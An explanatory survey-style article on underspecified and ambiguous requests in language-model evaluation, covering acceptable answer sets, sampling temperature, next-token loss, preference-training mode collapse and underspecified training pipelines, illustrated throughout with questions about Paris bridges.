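# Underspecified tasks and the evaluation of language models

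## What it means for a task to leave the answer open

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that take in text and produce text in reply. People write requests to them in ordinary words, which usually leave something out. For example, neither "Name a bridge in Paris" nor "How long is the bridge?" specifies which bridge. Someone who types the first probably doesn't care which bridge the model names, but someone who types the second wants the length of a particular one. The two requests need different replies, so anyone measuring how well a model does its job has to tell them apart.

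A person's intent is what they want, whether or not they state it. Their request is the words they type plus any accompanying context, such as earlier messages. The output is the text the model returns, and the acceptable set is all the outputs that would satisfy the intent. Two people can type the same words but want different things, so an output that satisfies one can fail the other.

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, give the acceptable set a formal definition. Let $M$ be all possible outputs, and let each constraint $c$ be a yes/no test on an output. Then

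$$A = \{\, y \in M : c(y) = 1 \ \text{for every}\ c \in C_{\text{exp}} \cup C_{\text{imp}} \,\}$$

where $C_{\text{exp}}$ holds the tests the person stated and $C_{\text{imp}}$ the tests the person expects without stating them. For "Name a bridge in Paris" the stated tests are that the thing is a bridge and that it is in Paris. The unstated ones might be that it still stands, and that the reply is a name and not an essay. An output that fails an unstated test has failed, just as surely as one that names a bridge in Rome.

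The same framework measures a task's specificity, or how much the task restricts which outputs are acceptable. If all outputs are equally likely beforehand, specificity is $\log_2(|M|/|A|)$ bits, where $M$ is the set of possible outputs and $A$ is the set of acceptable ones. If the possible outputs are 1,024 bridges, 32 of them in Paris, "Name a bridge in Paris" has a specificity of 5 bits, and a request that only one bridge satisfies has 10. "Write a poem" has a very low specificity.

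### Four cases with one bridge

"Name a bridge in Paris" has several correct answers that differ in meaning, such as the Pont Neuf, the Pont des Arts and the Pont Alexandre III. This is output variability, where the request is clear but more than one answer is acceptable. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of how to measure a model's uncertainty, includes 539 questions of this type, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". A good response simply gives one correct answer.

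The purpose of a request still matters a little when the answer is left open. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy". The user may want several words, so a model that gives only one could be interpreting the request too literally. Someone who asks for the name of a bridge while planning a walk might likewise prefer three names to one.

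"How long is the bridge?" is a case of input ambiguity because it has several readings that call for different answers. The user could mean any bridge, and even if they mean the Pont Neuf, which crosses two arms of the Seine with the tip of an island between them, the length could include or exclude the stretch over the island. The obvious good response is a clarifying question, and *Why Don't You Know?* scores its ambiguous questions on that basis. The paper starts with questions that have one answer, removes key context until annotators judge no reading more likely than another, and counts any committed answer as wrong, even one that happens to be correct.

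That rule suits questions designed to be unanswerable, but it seems too strict for daily use, where a model can also say "Assuming you mean the Pont Neuf" and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that research a topic and write it up, sorts replies into those that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing the gap. The last kind is the bad one, because the person may never learn that there was a choice. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) points out that answering at all commits the model to one interpretation.

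A model should choose between asking and assuming according to how much harm a wrong guess would do. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public statement of intended model behaviour, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Telling the user what it had assumed would do little to help once the files were gone.

Some evidence suggests that people agree a clarifying question is appropriate when enough information is missing. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two annotators judged 100 deliberately vague queries. Each chose to ask a question for at least 96% of the 50 queries that left out the least, and for all of the other 50. However, they could also see the complete version of each query, which makes missing information much easier to notice.

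The instruction "Describe the bridge briefly" sets a vague standard. One sentence is brief and three pages are not, but sensible readers will disagree about some descriptions of intermediate length. Scoring an output therefore requires judging whether it is brief enough. The set of acceptable descriptions is also effectively endless, so nobody could list them all.

Finally, one model may answer "Pont Neuf" and another "the Pont Neuf". These wordings are semantically equivalent, meaning that they give the same answer, and either is fine. *What Is a Clarification?* therefore counts responses with the same meaning as a single answer. Whether two responses have the same meaning depends on the task. For example, a copy-editor who wants to know whether the name takes an article would treat these two as different answers.

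### Ambiguous, vague, or only general

The length question and the brevity request leave the answer open in different ways. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) calls a task ambiguous when it gives too little information to identify a unique interpretation, and vague when it does not make clear where to draw the line. Either can leave a test item with more than one correct response, and the paper offers a framework for rating such items.

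Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, illustrate the difference between ambiguity and vagueness with single words. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it could mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no particular height at which a person becomes tall. A term can also be both. Even when "harmful" means emotional harm, it is often unclear whether a given remark qualifies. A clarifying question can therefore resolve a term's ambiguity without resolving its vagueness.

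Philosophers of language also distinguish ambiguous phrases, which have more than one meaning, from phrases that have one meaning but leave details open. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), a speaker with three sisters announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The phrase is clear but doesn't specify which sister. The entry's other example is an order for filet mignon that doesn't specify whether the meat should be cooked. A raw filet is a mistake at a restaurant but correct at a butcher's. By this strict standard, "the bridge" isn't ambiguous either, because it has one meaning even though it refers to different bridges in different settings. Writers on AI mostly ignore the distinction and call any request with several readings ambiguous.

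"Underspecified" is harder to define, because authors use it in incompatible ways. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reserves it for requests that pose a clear problem but omit a fact needed to solve it, and *LHAW* (2026), which deals with long tasks for AI agents, uses it in much the same way. "How long will it take me to walk to the Pont Neuf?" is underspecified in this sense if the person hasn't given a starting point. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, follow a wider usage from linguistics, in which every ambiguous sentence is underspecified but not every underspecified sentence is ambiguous. The wider sense is more useful for evaluation. A request is then underspecified if its words and context do not settle which outputs are acceptable. That covers the walking question and "How long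 is the bridge?", but not "Name a bridge in Paris", because it is clear which outputs are acceptable, even though there are many.

Leaving things out keeps speech short, and it is not a defect in how people talk, because inferring a meaning takes less effort than spelling it out. Wildenburg and colleagues cite "I'll meet you there", which leaves the place open but which listeners understand with almost no effort. Listeners fill the gap from common ground, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* traces to lectures Paul Grice gave in 1967. Stalnaker, in *Common Ground*, describes how the things speakers take for granted guide both what they choose to say and how they mean it. If two friends are standing beside the Pont Neuf, for example, one can ask how long the bridge is and the other will know which bridge is meant.

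A test question usually comes without the context needed to tell which reading is meant. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a real question in a widely used test set. The stored answer, Manchester City, fits if "the championship" means the top division of English football. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered Leicester City, which has played in the second division, officially called the Championship.

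People don't always have a preference about the details they leave out of a request. Wagner and colleagues distinguish pragmatic underspecification, where the speaker has an intention and expects the listener to infer it, from indifferent underspecification, where any outcome is fine. The listener can therefore fail by guessing wrong only in the pragmatic case. They also describe an intermediate case, in which people discover what they wanted only when they see an output they dislike. The set of acceptable answers isn't fully fixed when these people type the request, so even a careful reading couldn't recover it.

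### A typology of open questions

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) classifies questions by both whether they are specified well enough to judge an answer and whether their set of valid answers is finite.

| | Underspecified | Correctly specified |
|---|---|---|
| **Infinite answers** | "Why do people lie?" | "Write a poem about AI." |
| **Finite answers** | "Which continent is the most diverse?" | "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025." |

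A question in the left column may need clarifying (diverse in what respect?), so the column affects what a model should do. What an evaluator can do depends on the row. If the set of answers is finite, the evaluator can write it out and check outputs against it. If the set is infinite, the evaluator has to group outputs into types, for instance by the strategy a mathematical proof uses.

Sources disagree about where the boundary between the grid's columns lies. Kirsten and colleagues classify "Write a short story about a well-known chemist" as underspecified because many chemists would do. *Why Don't You Know?* treats "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert" as well specified, although many animals would do. "Name a bridge in Paris" could therefore go in either column. It is better treated as well specified, because a person who would be happy with any bridge has left out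 nothing that the model needs.

Kirsten and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500 questions from WildChat, a collection of about a million logged ChatGPT conversations. It labelled 288 as having several but countably many valid answers and 89 as having infinitely many, together about 75%. It also labelled more than 75% as underspecified. These shares are probably higher than for requests in general, because the sample included only messages of 15 to 100 characters that ended in a question mark, which leaves little room for detail. The study's human checks covered other tasks, not these labels. Still, open questions are clearly common among short ones.

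### How a model arrives at one answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same model can answer the same request with the Pont Neuf one time and the Pont des Arts the next.

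Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose three bridge names, each treated as a single token, have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 0.5, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 2, the highest falls to 0.47 and the lowest rises to 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely name approaches one.

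However, a high temperature does not guarantee a different answer. Kirsten and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 for a story about a well-known chemist. The samples they print from temperatures 1.0 and 1.5 are worded differently, but both are about Antoine Lavoisier. A single sample also reveals little about a model. Practitioners interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) complained that one output from model A could just as well have come from model B. They wanted to see many outputs, hoping for consistency on facts and variety in creative writing.

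The probabilities come from training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. The next-token loss is the penalty for giving low probability to the token that comes next. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often requests paired with good replies. In preference training, people or other models compare replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely.

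Developers test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks store one reference answer, or gold answer, for each task and score the model's output by comparing it with that answer.

### Three gaps between training and the score

Two models can have the same average next-token loss and still respond differently to a particular request. For example, if a person asks how long the bridge is, one model might reply with a length and the other with a question about which bridge the person means.

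The request does not determine the output. Even with one model and one wording, a request may have several readings or several correct answers. The choice among them then depends on the probabilities the model learned in training, the sampling temperature, or chance, rather than on the person's stated wishes.

A task can have acceptable answers that the reference answer leaves out. If a benchmark stores only "Pont Neuf" for "Name a bridge in Paris", a model that answers "Pont des Arts" scores zero, and so does one that answers "the Pont Neuf" if the comparison is strict enough. The mistake is in the answer key, so neither better training nor a clearer request from the user would fix the score.

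## What the training objective rewards when several outputs are acceptable

In pretraining, the loss for each token is $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of 3 bits. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its loss is the sum of their losses. For a passage $y$ that follows text $x$, this sum is $-\log_2 q(y \mid x)$.

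Suppose the line "Name a bridge in Paris" turns up many times in the training text, and writers follow it with "Pont Neuf" 60% of the time and "Pont des Arts" the other 40%. Let $p$ stand for these frequencies and $q$ for the model's probabilities. The expected loss, which is the average over everything the writers put, splits into two parts:

$$\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{1}{q(y)} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)}}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

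The entropy of the text measures how unpredictable the continuation is to someone who knows the frequencies. Here it is 0.97 bits. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the text to the model is the extra loss that comes from using the wrong probabilities. It is zero if $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. A model that gives the two bridges 90% and 10% has a KL divergence of 0.45 bits, so its expected loss is 0.97 + 0.45 = 1.42 bits.

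No model can change the entropy, so a model reaches the lowest possible loss by reproducing the writers' 60/40 split. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that more parameters and more data reduce only the KL divergence. Real models don't reach the minimum loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) assumed that reaching it would take infinite data, model size and computing power.

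For "Name a bridge in Paris" the 60/40 split is fine, since either bridge will do. It is less good for "How long is the bridge?" Suppose 60% of the people who wrote those words meant the Pont Neuf, 40% meant the Pont des Arts, and each got the right length. The ideal model then gives the two lengths in the same proportions, whoever is asking. A sampled reply fits the user's bridge with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, which is lower than the 0.60 from always answering about the Pont Neuf. The ideal model also asks which bridge the user means only as often as people in the training text asked. It has learned what people in general mean by the words, so it can do better for a particular user only if the context contains a clue, such as an earlier message about the Pont Neuf.

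### Credit for the recorded answer only

On a single training example, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the continuation in the text. If the text has "mother", any probability the model gave to "mom" does not lower the loss. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Tokens* that next-token loss treats equivalent wordings as errors. This is true of each example, but across many similar examples some writers use "mom", and the average loss is lowest when the model gives each word a probability that matches how often it is used. The objection is stronger for contexts that occur only once, where the model has to generalize from other text.

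As a remedy, Iyer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a Meta model from 2024, on about 8,000 sentences with a set of substitutes for each target noun. One version of their loss averages the log-probabilities of all the substitutes. It is lowest when the substitutes are equally probable, so it favors an even spread over the frequencies with which writers use each word. After the fragment "This word has appeared in 53", the ordinary model's top five predictions were all forms of "articles", while the altered models also predicted "searches", "episodes" and "cases". But those words mean different things, and so do "cake", "pie" and "cookie", which the paper treats as synonyms. Crediting a set of answers helps only if the set matches what the person wanted.

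### Probability divided among wordings

A language model assigns probabilities to strings, and many strings can have the same meaning. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of an answer compete for a fixed total of probability. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "U.S. of A.", a correct but rare wording, a lower probability than "Canada".

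When several wordings of one answer split its probability, the most likely string can express a less likely answer. For example, a model might assign probability 0.12 to each of five names for the Pont Neuf ("Pont Neuf", "the Pont Neuf", "Le Pont Neuf" and so on) and 0.40 to a single name for the Pont des Arts. The most likely string names the Pont des Arts, although the Pont Neuf is the more likely answer, at 0.60. Sampling at temperature 1 still produces the Pont Neuf 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5, if each wording is a single token, its share falls to 31%, and close to temperature zero it is almost zero. Developers often lower the temperature to get a model's best answer, but here that would select the less likely one.

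This problem comes from evaluating only one string, not from the next-token loss. A model that matches the frequency of every wording also matches the frequency of every meaning, because a meaning's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition among wordings as the total probability of all an answer's wordings minus the probability of the listed one. For "Pont Neuf", this is 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48. This competition can affect any test that scores multiple-choice options by their probability.

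In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many replies to each question and used another language model to reduce each reply to a short answer. They called a model semantically calibrated if, for example, among questions where 70% of its samples agree in meaning, the shared answer is correct about 70% of the time. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated on four sets of questions when they answered in a word or a sentence.

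Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss. If a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, lowering the probability of every wording of its favoured answers would reduce the loss. Pretraining should produce that change, provided the model can tell before it starts writing how likely it is to give each answer. They prove part of this argument and give partial support for the rest. It also fits their finding that calibration broke down when models reasoned at length before answering, and after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning. However, their test compares each answer with a single correct one, so good calibration on it would not reveal which bridge a user has in mind.

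### Learning from one of several correct answers

Fine-tuning on demonstrations applies the same loss to requests that are each paired with one good reply, even if many other replies would have been acceptable. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) ask when a learner can succeed with such data. They count any correct answer as success, whether or not it matches the demonstrator's habits. The learner has a list of hypotheses, one of them true, about which answers are correct for each question.

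The first counterexample has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two hypotheses. The first hypothesis accepts only 0 for every question, and the second accepts both answers. If the first is true, every demonstration is 0, which fits both hypotheses. Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations (equivalently, minimising the loss) makes the learner copy 0 on questions it has seen. On a new question it may wrongly answer 1, because a model that does so fits the training data equally well. More data doesn't help as long as nearly all the test questions are new. However, the theorem shows only that some of the tied models fail, so a learner with a sensible way of breaking ties could avoid those models.

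A second theorem removes the ties for learners that treat all correct answers as equally likely. For example, a demonstrator might always name the Pont Neuf. The true hypothesis accepts eleven bridges, and a false one accepts the Pont Neuf and nine wrong answers. Each demonstration has probability 1/11 under the true hypothesis and 1/10 under the false one, so the false one has the higher likelihood however many demonstrations there are. The resulting model gives a correct answer one time in ten.

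Joshi and colleagues then give a learner that works. It starts with equal weight on every hypothesis and always gives the answer with the most weight behind it. After each demonstration, it discards the hypotheses that reject the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of those that accept it but reject the learner's own. The total weight never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true hypothesis, so with $N$ hypotheses the learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, or 10 if there are 1,024. The bound doesn't depend on how many answers are correct.

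Nobody could run this method as written on a large network, because it would need a separate weight for every possible setting of the network's parameters. It is useful because it shows that demonstrations can teach correctness without teaching imitation. Joshi and colleagues give the extreme case where every answer to every question is correct. A learner can then do well without any data, even though no amount of data would let it copy one demonstrator's habits across infinitely many questions.

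In this framework, whether an answer is correct depends only on the question and the answer. That works for "Name a bridge in Paris" but not for "How long is the bridge?", where the correct answer also depends on who is asking.

### Only valid outputs, or all of them

The KL divergence in the next-token loss penalizes omissions more heavily than errors. A model that gives zero probability to something a writer wrote has an infinite expected loss. Putting 1% of its probability on bridges that don't exist, while otherwise matching the text, increases its expected loss by about 0.01 bits.

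Some compromise between omissions and errors is unavoidable in theory. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study a learner that sees more and more valid strings and knows only that the full set is one of a list of candidates. The learner is consistent if it eventually produces only valid strings, and it has breadth if it can produce every valid string it hasn't already seen. They prove that for most lists of candidates, no model that writes token by token can achieve both consistency and breadth, however much data it has.

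In a simple case, either every string is valid or all but one are, and the learner doesn't know which string, if any, is invalid. After any finite number of examples, a string that hasn't appeared may be the invalid one or may not have come up yet. Including it risks an error, and a learner that leaves it out could miss a valid output. The general proof shows that a learner that avoided both problems would reveal which candidate set of valid strings was the true one. Work by Gold and Angluin between 1967 and 1980 had shown that valid examples alone cannot identify the true set for most lists of candidates.

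The theorem rules out perfect coverage, which is a demanding standard. In the small case, a learner could leave out one unseen string at a time and miss almost nothing. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, give an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and still covers a positive share of the valid strings. Which combinations of error rate and coverage are possible depends on the list of candidates. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every error rate and level of coverage, some list allows exactly that combination and nothing stricter. It leaves open when accepting more errors would allow more coverage. Breadth, as Kalavasis and colleagues define it, also requires only that each valid output be possible, so a model that names the Pont des Arts once in a million replies would pass.

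Kalavasis and colleagues find that negative examples remove the obstacle. A learner that also sees invalid strings, labeled as such, can achieve both consistency and breadth for any countable list of candidates. They suggest that human feedback after pretraining can play this role. Such feedback is an imperfect substitute, because a rater who prefers "Pont Neuf" to "Pont des Arts" has not marked the second as invalid.

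### How preference training changes the split

Preference training usually turns people's choices into a reward, a number for each reply, and adjusts the model to earn more of it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising the reward alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring reply. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If $\pi_0$ holds the old probabilities, $\pi$ the new ones and $r$ the rewards, the aim is to maximise

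$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the new model to the old one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

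$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduces a method that starts from the same formula and trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model.

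Training multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of two replies by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their rewards. The table applies this to a model that, before this training, names the Pont Neuf 60% of the time and the Pont des Arts 40%.

| Reward advantage of the Pont Neuf | β | New split (Pont Neuf / Pont des Arts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 60 / 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 65 / 35 |
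| 0.1 | 0.05 | 92 / 8 |
| −0.1 | 0.05 | 17 / 83 |

When acceptable outputs earn equal rewards, training preserves the split between them that existed beforehand. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for a standard reinforcement learning method, provided that training converges. A rare but correct answer therefore stays rare relative to a common one, whatever the value of $\beta$. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues conclude that equal rewards and weak penalties, both common in practice, tend to make the training target itself a narrow range of outputs. They propose a small change to the rewards. In the example, with $\beta$ at 0.05, a bonus of 0.02 for the Pont des Arts would bring the split to 50/50.

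When a request is ambiguous, the difference in reward between two replies can reflect how many raters favor each interpretation. Reward models often use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that this difference is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first reply. If raters judge replies to "How long is the bridge?" as if they had typed the question, and 60% of them have the Pont Neuf in mind, the difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.05, training then turns a 60/40 split in the model's own replies into roughly 5,000 to 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this bias "preference collapse".

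A clarifying question might not do any better with these raters. They would prefer an answer giving the length of the Pont Neuf by 60 to 40, because most of them wanted that answer. They would prefer the question if no single reading had a majority, or if they could record how much a wrong guess bothered them.

### Where real training departs from the formula

Exact ties are rare when the reward comes from a trained model, because a reward learned from data always contains some error, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, note. With a weak penalty even a small error can decide between two acceptable answers, and the errors aren't all random. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had scored as equally correct, and found that the raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the reply that a pretrained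 model considered more typical. If the reward includes a bonus of $\alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$ for typical text, the optimum becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reward without the bonus. Two answers of equal true quality then no longer keep their old proportions. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, for example, a 60/40 split becomes 69/31.

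Zhang and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the pretrained model, but the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Those values can't be used directly in the formula, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. The pairs were also matched only on correctness, so some of the typical replies may have been more helpful in other ways, such as clarity.

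The formula describes the optimum of training, but developers often stop before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from where it started.

The effect of a strong penalty on success rates is also hard to predict. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) varied $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.3 while training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on tasks whose answers a program can check. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the model kept its variety on the PantryPlan task and had a success rate of 0.825 over eight attempts, slightly above the 0.797 of a rival method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On the MathIR task, the same penalty cut the success rate to 0.207, against 0.816 for the rival method. Training also does not always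 narrow the outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models, on some datasets, are more varied than the text they should match.

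## Why models with equal loss can behave differently

In practice, training ends at one of many models that are nearly as good as the best possible one. If a developer runs the same procedure twice and changes only the random seed, the two runs produce different parameters. The seed is a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples. Developers usually test the resulting model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. If both models do equally well on this test, it gives developers no reason to prefer either.

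D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many trained models with nearly equal expected loss on new data from the same source as the training data. These models may differ in whether they do what the developer wants in other settings, but their losses are too similar for the pipeline to select the ones that do.

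The paper's smallest example is an epidemic forecast. A standard epidemic model has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everybody can still catch the disease, so infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$ per day, and early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 both when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ and when $\beta = 0.25$ and $D = 20$, so both versions fit the early counts equally well. But at the peak, under 5% of the population has the disease in the first version and about 48% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model, the value of $D$ at which they started the search determined the forecast.

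Underspecification differs from a structural conflict, in which the best-scoring predictor has to rely on a misleading cue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink doctors had used to mark lesions they thought were cancerous. A model that ignored the ink would score worse, because the ink reflects a doctor's judgment, which may draw on information that isn't in the picture. But these marks are missing when no doctor has examined the patient yet.

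Retraining helps distinguish a structural conflict from underspecification. In a structural conflict, every well-trained copy of the model should share the flaw, whereas copies from an underspecified pipeline vary. A model that stops using the ink loses accuracy on the original test, but an underspecified pipeline may be able to return a good predictor with the same score as the bad ones, so an extra constraint could select it without lowering accuracy on that test.

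Language models can have both structural flaws and underspecified behavior. If a model gives each answer to "How long is the bridge?" as often as past writers did, regardless of who is asking, that is a structural flaw, because the lowest loss requires it. A model's response to a kind of request that hardly appears in the training text is underspecified, because it barely affects the loss.

### Stress tests on retrained models

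A stress test checks for a specific behaviour that the held-out score may miss. Stratified tests compare scores for different groups within the data, such as patients with different skin types. Other tests use data from a different source, such as photographs from a new type of camera. Contrastive tests change one detail of an input and check whether the output responds as it should. A contrastive test for a language model might replace "Pont Neuf" with "Pont des Arts" in a question about a bridge's length and check that the answer changes.

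D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, with different random seeds. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy 20 times, again changing only the seed, which gave 100 predictors. One task was to rate how similar two sentences were, and another was to work out whom a pronoun referred to.

The stress test measured how strongly the predictors linked jobs to gender. For the similarity task, the researchers took the rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" and subtracted the rating for the same pair with "a man" in place of "a woman". They did this for many jobs and correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each job in the United States. A predictor whose ratings did not depend on gender would show no correlation.

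| Task | Ordinary test score, lowest to highest | Correlation with job statistics, lowest to highest | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87–0.90 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.21 |
| Pronouns | 0.960–0.965 | 0.26–0.51 | 0.08 |

The ordinary scores barely differ, but the correlation with job statistics roughly doubles from the lowest predictor to the highest. Picking the predictor with the best ordinary score would therefore do little to avoid a stereotyped one. Predictors from the same pretrained copy also tended to give similar results, especially on pronouns, so pretraining had already determined part of the outcome.

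A third task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 predictors scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main held-out test. One stress test checks whether a predictor assumes that a sentence follows from another if they share most of their words. That assumption fails for "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". Accuracy on this test had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with held-out accuracy. The correlations were 0.40 and 0.43 for two tests with spelling mistakes, so held-out accuracy sometimes gives some information about stress-test accuracy.

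If a developer trains several copies and keeps the one that does best on one stress test, that copy may not do best on others, because most of the language stress tests were only weakly correlated with one another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) finds that success may not carry over even between two tests of the same property, in this case a mathematical guarantee that slight changes to an image cannot change the label a model gives it. The correlation between a seed's robustness on one test set and its robustness on another was at least 0.966 for models that read handwritten digits, but fell as low as 0.311 for models that detect frost on Mars.

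Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, propose a numerical measure of the problem. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models that a given architecture can represent. Let $\mathcal{H}'$ be the largest subset whose members all have low training and validation loss, but of which any two disagree on nearly all data from a different source. The degree of underspecification is the ratio of the volumes of these sets:

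$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H}')}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H})}$$

The definition is too strict if taken literally, because it covers tasks with yes/no labels, where three models cannot all disagree with one another about the same input. In practice, Teney and colleagues train several models together, penalize them for responding to the same features, and treat the number that still score well as the sign of underspecification. In one example, three such models gave the same answers to most questions about photographs but relied on different parts of the image. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, held-out scores aren't enough to identify the model that will do best on data from elsewhere.

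### What unlimited data would leave open

More data would remove some of these ties but not all of them. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, apply the idea of non-identifiability to language models. A property is non-identifiable if no amount of data can establish whether a model has it. They describe three forms:

- In functional non-identifiability, two models give the same probabilities to all text that can occur, but they continue impossible prompts differently.
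- In ε-non-identifiability, every prompt can occur, but some are so rare that two models can treat them very differently while their losses differ by less than a tiny amount ε.
- In parameter non-identifiability, two models with different parameters compute exactly the same probabilities, so they behave identically until someone fine-tunes them.

Their example of the functional form is a toy language, $a^n b^n$, which contains strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Two rules define it: the a's and b's are equal in number, and no a comes after a b.

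1. The KL divergence, the part of the loss that a model can change, is a sum over every possible prompt $x$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x p(x)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that a string begins with $x$, and the other factor compares the text's next-token probabilities after $x$ with the model's.

2. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so no string in the language begins with it and $p(x)$ is zero.
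3. Its term in the sum is therefore zero, whatever the model does after abaa.
4. One model might add bb, which makes the letters equal in number and so keeps the first rule. Another might add a single b and stop. Their losses are the same.
5. Collecting more strings doesn't help, because abaa will never be among them.

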